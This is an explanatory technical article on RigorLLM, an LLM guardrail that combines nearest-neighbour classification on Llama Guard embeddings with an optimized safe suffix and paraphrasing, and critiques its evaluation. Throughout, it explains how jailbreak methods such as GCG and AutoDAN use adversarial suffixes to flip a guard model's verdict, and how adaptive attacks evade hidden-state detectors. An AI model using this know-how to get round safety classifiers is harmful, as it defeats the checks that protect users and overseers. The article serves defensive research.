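# RigorLLM: a guardrail that combines nearest-neighbor classification with a language model's judgment

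## What a guardrail does, and how jailbreaks defeat it

RigorLLM, short for Resilient Guardrails for Large Language Models, checks the text going into or coming out of a large language model and flags harmful content. Zhuowen Yuan, Bo Li and five co-authors from four American universities and Salesforce Research presented it in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. They designed it to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts altered so that a model or its safety checks fail to treat a harmful request as harmful.

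Before receiving any prompts, RigorLLM (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) converts labeled harmful and harmless texts into vectors and adds artificially generated harmful examples. When a prompt arrives, RigorLLM attaches a fixed string, called the safe suffix, and uses a language model to write paraphrases and summaries of the result. A nearest-neighbor classifier compares every version with the stored examples, and Llama Guard, a guardrail from Meta, also classifies them all. RigorLLM then uses a weighted average of the two results to decide whether the prompt is harmful.

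### Guardrails and refusal training

*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a language model's input or output and determines whether and how to act on it to reduce a risk. The action is usually to block the prompt or replace the answer with a stock refusal. The guardrail does not change the language model itself.

Refusal training, by contrast, changes the model. Developers use ratings of its answers to adjust its weights until it tends to decline harmful requests. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) call the result an embedded rail. People who later build products on the model cannot easily change such a rail, and adding a new one can require many labeled answers. These builders can replace or retune a separate guardrail without changing the model, but it adds computation to each message and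 raises some false alarms.

Most developers want both a guardrail and a model that refuses harmful requests itself. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a successful attack as one where the guardrail allows the prompt and the model still produces a harmful answer. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the same attacks defeat both. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through when the misses are independent and 10% when they coincide. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when any one fails.

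### The four systems RigorLLM was compared with

Yuan and colleagues compared RigorLLM with four guardrails as they existed in 2023 and early 2024. The OpenAI moderation API and the Perspective API are classifiers with fixed categories. NeMo Guardrails prompts a general-purpose language model for a judgment, and Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to make such judgments.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation API. OpenAI replaced the final layer of a small GPT model with eight outputs, one per category of unwanted content, and trained the model on labeled text that included traffic from its own products. The version in the RigorLLM comparison had 11 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, and returned a probability for each. OpenAI has since released omni-moderation-latest,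 a model that also handles images. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) evaluates this newer model.

Jigsaw, a Google unit, built the Perspective API to score online comments for attributes such as toxicity, insult and threat. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a compact multilingual model that works on the raw bytes of a text instead of a fixed vocabulary, which makes it harder to evade with misspellings and emojis. Toxicity here means roughly rudeness that drives people out of a discussion, so a polite request for help with fraud can score low even when the classifier works as intended.

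That mismatch is part of the case for using larger language models as guardrails. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists several objections to the older moderation tools. They do not distinguish a user's message from a model's answer, although users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. Each tool enforces one fixed policy and relies on a small model, and customers cannot fine-tune it.

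NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, sits between the user and the language model and runs rules that the developer writes. A ready-made input rule uses a language model to decide whether to let each incoming message through, and an output rule does the same for answers. When Rebedea and colleagues used both rules with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. Without the rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93% of the harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues used only the input rule, which gives a yes or no but no probability.

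For Llama Guard, Meta fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 labeled prompts and responses. Its input contains a written policy as well as the conversation. The default policy has six categories:

- violence and hate
- sexual content
- criminal planning
- guns and illegal weapons
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm

A developer can substitute other categories by editing the policy text. Llama Guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the content is unsafe, it then lists the categories violated. The probability of that first word is the harmfulness score.

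### How a suffix changes the verdict

A guardrail of this kind produces its verdict in the same way that a chatbot produces its next word, and this gives an attacker an opening. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, spell out the calculation. For an input $x$, the model assigns a raw score $z$ to each of the two possible label words, and the scores convert to a probability:

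$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, and both scores depend on the whole input, including any text an attacker adds at the end. Suppose "unsafe" leads by 2 points for a plain harmful request, which gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.88. If an added string shifts the difference by 4 points toward "safe", that probability falls to 0.12 and the request passes. A human reader would still see the same request, followed by some odd text.

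Such a string is an adversarial suffix, and attackers find it by automated search. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), published in 2023, uses a model's gradients to guide the search and tends to produce unreadable text. AutoDAN, from the same year, uses a genetic algorithm to produce jailbreak prompts that people can read. Both methods were made to get chat models to comply with harmful requests, but their output can also disturb a separate guardrail whose only task is to classify. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to guardrails built on language models sharing the weaknesses of those models. Inan and colleagues themselves warned that Llama Guard might be open to prompt injection, in which text in the input acts as an instruction and alters or bypasses the check.

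Unfamiliar input may be another cause. Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models, meaning how well their stated confidence matches their actual accuracy. Under jailbreak attacks, calibration was generally worse for classifying prompts than for classifying responses, and they conjecture that this is because attacked prompts differ more from ordinary text than responses do. WildGuard, a guard model with an F1 score (a measure explained below) of 92.8% on the attacked prompts, still had an average gap of 34.9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On a broader set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, so low confidence is not a reliable way to detect wrong verdicts.

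The system an attacker optimizes against heavily affects what an attack test can show. Yuan and colleagues tested RigorLLM only with transfer attacks, in which the attacker optimizes a string on one model and then tries it on another. They took two ready-made GCG strings, optimized on the open chat models Vicuna and Guanaco, and optimized a third on Vicuna themselves. For AutoDAN, they optimized a separate string for each request on Llama 2 7B, the model from which Meta made Llama Guard. To succeed, these strings had to work on a different system and on a different task, classifying requests rather than answering them.

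An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it. Against RigorLLM, such an attacker would search for prompts that get past the nearest-neighbor classifier and Llama Guard together, with the safe suffix in place. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only adaptive attacks with ample computing power give a convincing measure of robustness. In tests of prompt-injection defenses on the model Qwen3-4B, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Those defenses protect AI agents from instructions planted in the material they process, so the figures do not carry over to RigorLLM, but the higher success rate of adaptive attacks is still relevant.

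### The test sets and the measures

Yuan and colleagues tested ordinary moderation on two datasets that mix harmful and harmless text, and tested resistance to jailbreaks on a third that contains only harmful text.

Markov and colleagues built the OpenAI Moderation Dataset by labeling 1,680 samples of web text and model-generated text according to OpenAI's own categories, so it suits OpenAI's classifier better than its rivals. Yuan and colleagues set aside 129 samples for building RigorLLM and tested on the other 1,551, of which 522 were harmful.

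*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to what a chatbot receives. It contains 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna in March and April 2023. The Perspective API screened out many prompts that were very probably harmless, and four researchers labeled the prompts that remained. About 7.1% of the whole set is toxic. Yuan and colleagues took the first 1,000 prompts of the test half, of which 223 are toxic, about three times the overall rate.

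The higher rate of toxic prompts raises any detector's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. A detector that catches 80% of toxic prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a precision of 82% when 22.3% of prompts are toxic, but only 55% when 7.1% are.

AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG. Its Harmful Behaviors portion contains 500 harmful instructions that most safety-trained models refuse when asked directly. Yuan and colleagues used 100 of them, both with and without adversarial strings.

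Accuracy is a poor measure of a guardrail because harmful prompts are rare in normal use. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate on that category. Researchers therefore report both precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags.

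Suppose a guardrail scores ten prompts, four of them harmful. From highest score to lowest, they are harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, and then four more harmless. If the threshold falls after the fourth prompt, the guardrail flags four prompts, three of which are harmful, so precision is 3/4. Those three are among four harmful prompts in total, so recall is also 3/4.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of the two:

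$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In this example, F1 is 0.75. A stricter threshold that flags only the first two prompts raises precision to 1 but lowers recall to 1/2, which gives an F1 of 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. On ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues measured the OpenAI API's precision at 84.3% and its recall at 11.7%, for an F1 of only 20.6%.

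**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on a single threshold. A common way to estimate it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each harmful prompt. In the example, those values are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, giving an AUPRC of about 0.85. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking's score is roughly the share of harmful prompts in the set. Yuan and colleagues could not compute AUPRC for NeMo Guardrails because the metric needs a graded score.

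**HDR**, the harmful content detection rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail flags. In the example it is 3/4, the same as recall. Yuan and colleagues report it for AdvBench, where every prompt is harmful and a false alarm is therefore impossible. A detector that flags everything it receives gets a perfect score there, and F1 would not expose it either, since precision on an all-harmful set is always 1. On the mixed datasets the same detector does badly:

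| Test set | Prompts used | Harmful | Result of flagging every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation Dataset | 1,551 | 522 (34%) | F1 of 0.50 |
| ToxicChat | 1,000 | 223 (22%) | F1 of 0.36 |
| AdvBench | 100 | 100 (100%) | HDR of 100% |

Wang and colleagues ask evaluators to report the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that a guardrail wrongly flags, alongside any measure of attacks stopped. To do this in a jailbreak test, an evaluator would also have to attach the adversarial strings to harmless requests and count how many the guardrail flags.

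## Classifying prompts by their nearest neighbors, with generated examples

Llama Guard classifies a prompt by generating a word. RigorLLM's other classifier finds the labeled texts most similar to the prompt and uses their labels to classify it. This method is k-nearest-neighbor classification (kNN), where k is the number of texts it finds. Yuan and colleagues added it because they expected it to withstand adversarial suffixes. They argue that a suffix can change how a model responds to a request without changing what the request means. If texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, a harmful request with a suffix added should stay close to other harmful requests.

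The vectors, or embeddings, come from Llama Guard. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, Llama Guard computes a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. RigorLLM uses the hidden state at the last token to represent the whole text. It then finds the k stored embeddings closest to this one and gives each category a probability. In a preprint of March 2024, Yuan and colleagues set k to 16. Their example is a criminal-planning request followed by an adversarial string. Llama Guard gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.073, while the nearest-neighbor method gave it 0.938. Since 0.938 is about 15/16, apparently 15 of the 16 nearest texts were harmful.

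### The stored examples

Yuan and colleagues took the labeled texts from five public datasets and sorted them into 20 harmful categories and one benign category:

| Source | Texts | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions | 330 | 11 harmful |
| OpenAI Moderation Dataset | 129 | 8 harmful |
| ToxicChat, training half | first 1,000 records | 1 harmful |
| HotpotQA, questions that require combining several facts | 1,000 | benign |
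| MT-bench, questions for testing chatbots | 80 | benign |

RigorLLM therefore stores labeled examples from both datasets that Yuan and colleagues used to test ordinary moderation. They list only the HotpotQA and MT-bench questions as benign, so it is unclear how they used the harmless records in the ToxicChat sample.

The benign questions cover only a narrow range of what people ask chatbots. Few requests to write code, edit letters or invent stories resemble a HotpotQA question. A kNN classifier always finds k neighbors, however distant they are, so an unusual but harmless prompt may have mostly harmful neighbors. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a filter that avoids this problem by storing only harmful queries, on the grounds that these cluster tightly while benign ones vary widely. The filter compares a new query's average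 distance to its nearest stored queries with a threshold, so it can let through a query that is far from all of them.

### Generating more harmful examples

HEx-PHI has an average of 30 texts per category, and the OpenAI sample has about 15. Yuan and colleagues thought this was too few for a resilient classifier, because real harmful content is broad and differs from what they had collected. So they generated more examples for each harmful category by adapting a method from *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) for writing text under constraints, such as a story that must include certain words.

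The method adjusts a text in many small steps. Words can't be changed gradually, so Qin and colleagues use a soft sequence, which holds one number, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. The softmax function turns the logits at a position into probabilities, such as 70% "steal" and 30% "take". An algorithm can then change these probabilities slightly and calculate whether the result is better.

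"Better" here means lower in energy. For a soft sequence $x$, RigorLLM's energy combines a similarity score and a fluency score, each with a weight λ:

$$E(x) = -\lambda_{\text{sim}} f_{\text{sim}}(x) - \lambda_{\text{flu}} f_{\text{flu}}(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

The second formula turns energy into probability, so that sequences with high scores are more likely. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean covering every possible sequence, but Langevin dynamics, the sampling method, does not need it. Taking logarithms gives $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $x$, the direction in which probability rises fastest is simply $-\nabla E(x)$, the direction in which energy falls fastest. Each step moves that way and adds random noise $\epsilon$:

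$$x^{(n+1)} = x^{(n)} - \eta \nabla E(x^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

In the preprint, Yuan and colleagues report a λ of 0.5, a step size η of 0.1 and 1,000 steps per sequence. They reduce the noise on a schedule but do not give the schedule's values. Qin and colleagues typically lowered the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, which they describe as a shift from exploration to optimization.

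The samples become less varied as the noise falls. With small steps and noise of standard deviation σ, the process settles into a distribution proportional to $e^{-2\eta E/\sigma^2}$. For η = 0.1, this equals the intended distribution when σ is about 0.45. At σ = 0.1 it becomes $e^{-20E}$, which concentrates the samples heavily around the lowest-energy points.

The fluency score compares the probabilities at each position, $q_t$, with those that a reference language model, Llama 2 7B, predicts from the preceding positions:

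$$f_{\text{flu}}(x) = \sum_{t} \sum_{v} p_{\text{LM}}(v \mid x_{<t}) \log q_t(v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Given the preceding positions, the score at position $t$ is highest when $q_t$ matches the model's prediction exactly. The similarity score is the sum of the cosine similarities between the sequence's embedding $e_x$ and the embeddings of the $n$ collected texts $y_i$ in the category:

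$$f_{\text{sim}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_x \cdot e_{y_i}}{\|e_x\| \, \|e_{y_i}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Qin and colleagues had used a different similarity score, which counts short runs of words shared with a reference text. Similarity and fluency can conflict. When they removed the score from a story-writing task, human ratings of grammar rose from 4.17 to 4.54, but ratings of overall coherence fell from 2.83 to 2.69.

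Qin and colleagues finish by converting the soft sequence into text. Choosing the most probable token at each position can produce clumsy sentences, so they choose only among tokens that a language model considers likely. Yuan and colleagues skip this stage because kNN needs only an embedding, which they can compute directly from the probabilities. This also avoids decoding errors, but nobody can read the generated examples to check that they are harmful. The fluency score also favors a spread of plausible words at each position over a single word, so some of the embeddings may represent blends that no user could type.

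### Where the similarity score is highest

The formula for similarity has a consequence that Yuan and colleagues do not discuss. If $\hat{e}$ denotes a vector scaled to length 1, the sum simplifies to a single product:

$$f_{\text{sim}}(x) = \hat{e}_x \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{e}_{y_i}$$

This is largest when $\hat{e}_x$ points in the mean direction of the scaled examples. Suppose a category has two examples, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A generated point in the same direction as either example scores 1 + 0 = 1, while a point halfway between them, at 45 degrees, scores 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. The score is highest in the middle of the category, even if no real text lies there. If the score counted only the closest example, a point in the direction of either example would score 1 and the halfway point would score 0.71.

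All the generated sequences in a category have the same target, so any variety must come from the noise, the fluency score and perhaps the starting points. This fits poorly with the aim of covering a broad range of harmful content. In a category that combines, say, malware and phone scams, new examples would move toward the region between the two. The similarity score also grows with the number of collected texts, so with a fixed λ it outweighs fluency more in large categories than in small ones.

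Yuan and colleagues state that their method bounds the distance between the distributions of generated and validation data, but they give no bound, and the energy function does not impose one. The function rewards similarity, but a sequence that is fluent enough can still score well overall with low similarity.

### What the generated examples add

The preprint reports how RigorLLM's AUPRC on the OpenAI Moderation Dataset changes with the number of generated examples per category:

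| Generated examples per category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 |
| 20 | 0.815 |
| 40 | 0.823 |
| 60 | 0.830 |
| 80 | 0.839 |
| 100 | 0.841 |
| 150 | 0.843 |
| 200 | 0.843 |

The rise is steady up to about 100 examples, the number in the main experiments. When Yuan and colleagues removed kNN, AUPRC was 0.835. With only the collected texts, kNN lowered AUPRC, and it still did so with 60 generated examples per category. With 100, kNN raised AUPRC by just 0.006, and they report no repeated runs that would show whether a difference this small is reliable. F1 improved more, from 0.765 without kNN to 0.791 with it.

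The drop in AUPRC at zero examples may be partly due to the fusion weight, which sets how much kNN counts toward the final prediction. A weight of zero would ignore kNN and bring AUPRC back to 0.835, so Yuan and colleagues probably did not choose a new weight for each row.

The table also does not show that Langevin dynamics was necessary. The method adds 2,000 harmful points at 100 per category, which makes harmful neighbors more common in general. Since the similarity score favors the mean direction, a natural control would be to add noisy copies of each category's mean embedding instead. Yuan and colleagues did not report this control, or one using harmful texts written by a language model.

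### What kNN adds under attack

The case for kNN is much stronger on the attacked AdvBench prompts. Yuan and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured HDR, the share of these harmful prompts that the system flagged:

| System | First ready-made GCG string | Second ready-made GCG string | GCG string optimized on Vicuna | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
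| RigorLLM without kNN | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| RigorLLM without Llama Guard's verdict | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complete RigorLLM | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

kNN accounts for nearly all of the resistance to these attacks. RigorLLM performed only slightly better than Llama Guard when kNN was removed, and no worse than before when Llama Guard's verdict was removed instead. On ordinary moderation, however, removing Llama Guard's verdict lowered AUPRC from 0.841 to 0.813 and F1 from 0.791 to 0.731, slightly below the scores of Llama Guard alone.

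The high detection rates have two possible explanations. Yuan and colleagues hypothesize that the attacked prompts stayed close to similar harmful requests, but they do not report how far the strings moved the embeddings. Alternatively, any prompt with a strange string attached may land among harmful examples, which outnumber the benign questions once the generated ones are included. Only the second explanation predicts many false alarms when the same strings are attached to harmless requests.

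### The shared dependence on Llama Guard

In the row "without Llama Guard's verdict", RigorLLM still ran Llama Guard on every prompt to obtain the embedding, but excluded its verdict from the average. An attack that disrupts Llama Guard's internal processing could therefore affect both classifiers.

The two can still fail separately. A language model calculates its score for each possible next word from the last token's final hidden state $h$. If RigorLLM takes its embedding from that layer, the gap between Llama Guard's two scores is approximately

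$$z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} = (w_{\text{unsafe}} - w_{\text{safe}}) \cdot h$$

where the vectors $w$ are fixed weights for the two words. The verdict thus depends on the position of $h$ along a single direction, while kNN compares embeddings in all of their dimensions. A suffix that shifts $h$ just far enough along that direction can reverse the verdict and leave most of the neighbors unchanged. This would explain the example in which Llama Guard's probability was 0.073 and kNN's was 0.938. It also means that an attacker who wanted to defeat kNN would pursue a different goal, moving $h$ toward the benign examples.

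The preprint contains a partial test. Yuan and colleagues optimized one string to make Llama Guard output "safe", and RigorLLM without Llama Guard's verdict still detected 100% of the prompts containing it. The attack's strength is uncertain because the preprint lists Llama Guard's own HDR under it as 0 in one table and 0.82 in another. Even a strong attack of this kind would have affected the embedding only as a side effect, since the string was optimized against Llama Guard's answer. The ICML version replaces this attack with AutoDAN.

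Attacked prompts may not always stay near harmful ones. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed prompts through the layers of chat models and found that jailbreak prompts began near harmful requests but moved toward benign ones in later layers. Llama Guard is trained differently from a chat model, so its embeddings may not shift this way. If they do, the final layer would be poorly suited to finding harmful neighbors.

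### The theory of kNN's robustness

Yuan and colleagues cite *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) to support the claim that kNN is robust. That paper measures robustness as the distance an attacker must move an input to change its label. This distance depends heavily on k and on how well separated the classes are.

If k stays fixed as the number of stored examples grows, robustness falls to zero wherever both labels occur. Suppose half the texts in some region are harmful. A group of 16 neighbors then has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being all harmful, and the same chance of being all harmless. With enough stored examples, both kinds of group will exist within any small distance of a given prompt, so moving the prompt slightly can change the result. kNN with a fixed k is still robust deep inside regions where every text has the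 same label.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the robustness of kNN in regions with mixed labels approaches that of the best possible classifier. Their proof only covers values of k that grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn \log n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of stored examples. They call such values too high to use in practice.

RigorLLM uses a k of 16, far lower than the formula gives. It has at most about 4,500 stored examples, including 2,000 generated ones, and the hidden states of Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions. Ignoring a constant factor that the theorem leaves open, the formula gives a k of about 12,500, more than the total number of examples. Even with a single dimension, it would give 195. These theorems describe what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, so they do not prove that RigorLLM's classifier is fragile. They support its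 robustness only to the extent that harmful and harmless prompts are well separated in Llama Guard's embeddings, and Yuan and colleagues did not measure that separation.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's remedy was a modified single-neighbor classifier that discards stored points too close to points with the opposite label. RigorLLM instead adds points, and it does not check how close they are to benign ones. In Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's experiments, attacks developed on a substitute classifier were less effective against nearest-neighbor classifiers than attacks that used full knowledge of the target, and attacks developed on neural networks were the least effective. This fits RigorLLM's success against strings optimized on other models.

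The analysis also assumes that the attacker moves the classified vector only a limited distance. In RigorLLM, the attacker changes the text and a neural network computes the vector, so a short suffix could move the vector a long way. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) attacked a similar system, an image classifier that applies kNN to a neural network's hidden layers. They replaced the all-or-nothing count of neighbors with a smooth approximation so they could use gradients to search for attacks. By changing each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, they cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.8% to 17.4%.

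Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker cannot change it by a fraction of a word, but similar attacks have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues adapted GCG to evade HiddenDetect, a detector that compares hidden states at the final token with a fixed "refusal" direction. The attack both escaped detection and obtained a harmful answer in 78% of cases on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Their own detector, which tracks how a prompt's benign neighbors change from layer to layer, still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. Neighbor-based detection can withstand some adaptive attacks, but this detector uses much more information than the single hidden state RigorLLM uses.

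### kNNGuard, a later nearest-neighbor guardrail

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) also classifies prompts by the hidden states of their neighbors, but it takes these from a general-purpose model with no safety-specific fine-tuning. It needs only 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable prompts for each task and generates no more. Ronchetti (2026) explains in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* that the system reads the last token's hidden state at nine layers and finds the 13 nearest examples at each. Closer neighbors get more weight, as do layers that separate the two classes better. A small, separate text encoder supplies a second kNN score. If one score is clearly more confident, kNNGuard uses it alone. Otherwise, it blends the two.

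This design avoids RigorLLM's reliance on one guardrail's final hidden state. Mindgard, a security company, developed the system with Lancaster University. The company's summary, *kNNGuard* (2026), reports that across six kinds of task, the system had an average F1 of 87.4% and took about 47 milliseconds per prompt. The false positive and false negative rates add up to 26.3% on average. The system did best at deciding whether a prompt was on topic, with an F1 of 99.1% for coding instructions and 95.3% for medical prompts. It did worse on safety, jailbreak and prompt-injection tasks, which are closer to RigorLLM's purpose.

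Ronchetti found a weakness in kNNGuard that may also affect RigorLLM. The hidden state at the last token changes systematically as a text gets longer, so a long prompt can be far from short stored examples regardless of its content. Ronchetti measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). On a content-safety dataset, the hidden-state part of kNNGuard averaged 0.742 for texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for texts over 1,000. Adding a second set of longer examples for longer prompts raised the average for texts over 1,000 tokens to 0.722. Also reading the hidden state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828.

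## The safe suffix, the paraphrases and the combined verdict

The safe suffix should counteract any adversarial string in a prompt, and the paraphrases and summaries should make RigorLLM's verdict depend less on exact wording.

### The minimax objective

A chat model that begins its answer with "Sure" usually goes on to comply, so attackers look for strings that make such an opening likely. Yuan and colleagues look for a string that makes it unlikely even when an attacker's string is present. If the model reads the user's request $r$, then an adversarial suffix $a$, then the safe suffix $d$, the objective is

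$$\min_{d} \, \max_{a} \; P(\text{reply begins with "Sure"} \mid r, a, d)$$

The maximum is the worst that any adversarial suffix can do against a given safe suffix. The minimum selects the safe suffix with the mildest worst case. Suppose the probability of "Sure" is 0.05 under one attack and 0.60 under another with candidate A, but 0.30 and 0.40 with candidate B. The minimum selects B because its worst case is only 0.40, even though its average is slightly higher than A's.

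Nobody can check every possible string, so Yuan and colleagues use GCG to improve the adversarial suffix and the safe suffix in turn, holding the other fixed each time. In the preprint, they report five rounds on Vicuna-7B with 1,000 steps per suffix in each round, or 10,000 steps in total. They then keep only the safe suffix. They note that optimizing a safe suffix with no attack present could also help, but they expect the attack to make it more general.

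This procedure does not guarantee a solution to the minimax problem. Each step improves the safe suffix against one fixed attack string, so a new search against the finished suffix might find a string that defeats it.

The objective also uses Vicuna rather than Llama Guard. It lowers the probability that Vicuna agrees to a request, but RigorLLM needs Llama Guard to output "unsafe" and the embedding to stay near harmful examples, so the suffix has to transfer to a different model and task. In the paper's worked example, the suffix is a jumble of punctuation and stray words ending in "identify harmful", which might well push a classifier toward "unsafe" too.

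The objective also doesn't include harmless requests. A suffix that made Vicuna refuse everything would therefore score very well, but if that effect carried over to Llama Guard, it would flag harmless requests as harmful.

### Two related defenses

Other researchers optimized defensive strings at about the same time, but to protect the chat model directly. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) tunes a 20-token suffix to make refusal more likely. To simulate an attacker, the algorithm applies the most effective of three attacks to each request every 50 steps: GCG strings, handwritten jailbreaks or PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

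Zhou and colleagues tuned the suffix on Llama 2 7B, and it cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 from 50% to 6%. The average success rate against GPT-4 of six attacks from a broader benchmark, four of which they had not used in tuning, fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. The suffix also lowered Vicuna-13B's score on MT-bench, a test of conversation quality, from 6.57 to 5.96.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, place their defensive string before the prompt. Like Yuan and colleagues, they alternate between improving the attack and improving the defense, but they include harmless requests in the optimization. They optimize the string to minimize a weighted sum of two losses, one for failing to refuse attacked requests and one for failing to answer ordinary questions properly. On Vicuna-7B, the average success rate of five attacks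 fell from 70.8% to 1.8%, and the MT-bench score rose from 6.55 to 6.68. Giving more weight to ordinary questions made the model more useful but less robust.

Both defenses were weaker against attackers who adapted to them. When Mo and colleagues let attackers optimize with the defense in place, GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 1% to 23%, and AutoDAN's rose from 5% to 37%. Zhou and colleagues found little loss of protection in their own adaptive tests, but Nasr and colleagues later used stronger attacks against the same defense and reached success rates of 96% and 98%. RigorLLM's suffix has been tested only against strings that were optimized without it.

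### What the suffix adds

Yuan and colleagues removed the suffix and the rewriting separately. The table gives HDR on the attacked AdvBench prompts, and AUPRC and F1 on the OpenAI Moderation Dataset:

| System | First ready-made GCG string | Second ready-made GCG string | GCG string optimized on Vicuna | AutoDAN | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete RigorLLM | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.791 |
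| Without the safe suffix | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.842 | 0.784 |
| Without paraphrases and summaries | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

The suffix adds nine detections among 400 attacked prompts, which all come from the same 100 requests. It could not have added many more, since RigorLLM already flagged at least 96% without it. The results without kNN are a better guide to how much the suffix helps Llama Guard, whose HDR rose by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the attack, when the suffix and the rewriting were used together.

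The suffix made almost no difference on ordinary moderation. With it, AUPRC was 0.001 lower and F1 was 0.007 higher. There is therefore no sign that it caused many false alarms on this dataset, despite the missing term for harmless requests.

The suffix may also unintentionally affect kNN. RigorLLM takes each embedding from the last token, and the suffix makes every incoming prompt end in the same string. The stored examples apparently lack the suffix, since Yuan and colleagues don't mention one when they describe embedding them. The shared ending could shift all prompt embeddings in a common direction, perhaps toward the harmful examples. The stable F1 score suggests that any such shift was small on the OpenAI data.

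### Paraphrases and summaries

Guardrails can change their verdict when only the wording of a text changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on paraphrases of chatbot responses. Half of the responses that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Only 0.25% of the responses it confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe.

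RigorLLM's remedy is to classify several wordings and average the results. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) use a similar method in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. A chat model answers several rewritten versions of a prompt, a majority vote decides whether to refuse, and the method returns one of the answers from the winning side. A small trained network chooses among seven kinds of rewriting, including paraphrase, summary, translation and spelling correction.

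Rewriting a prompt with a language model can destroy an adversarial string because the model tends to turn it into meaningful text. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a summary turned a GCG string full of code fragments into a request for humor and "dice and quip formats". The summary kept the harmful request but removed the exact tokens the attack depended on.

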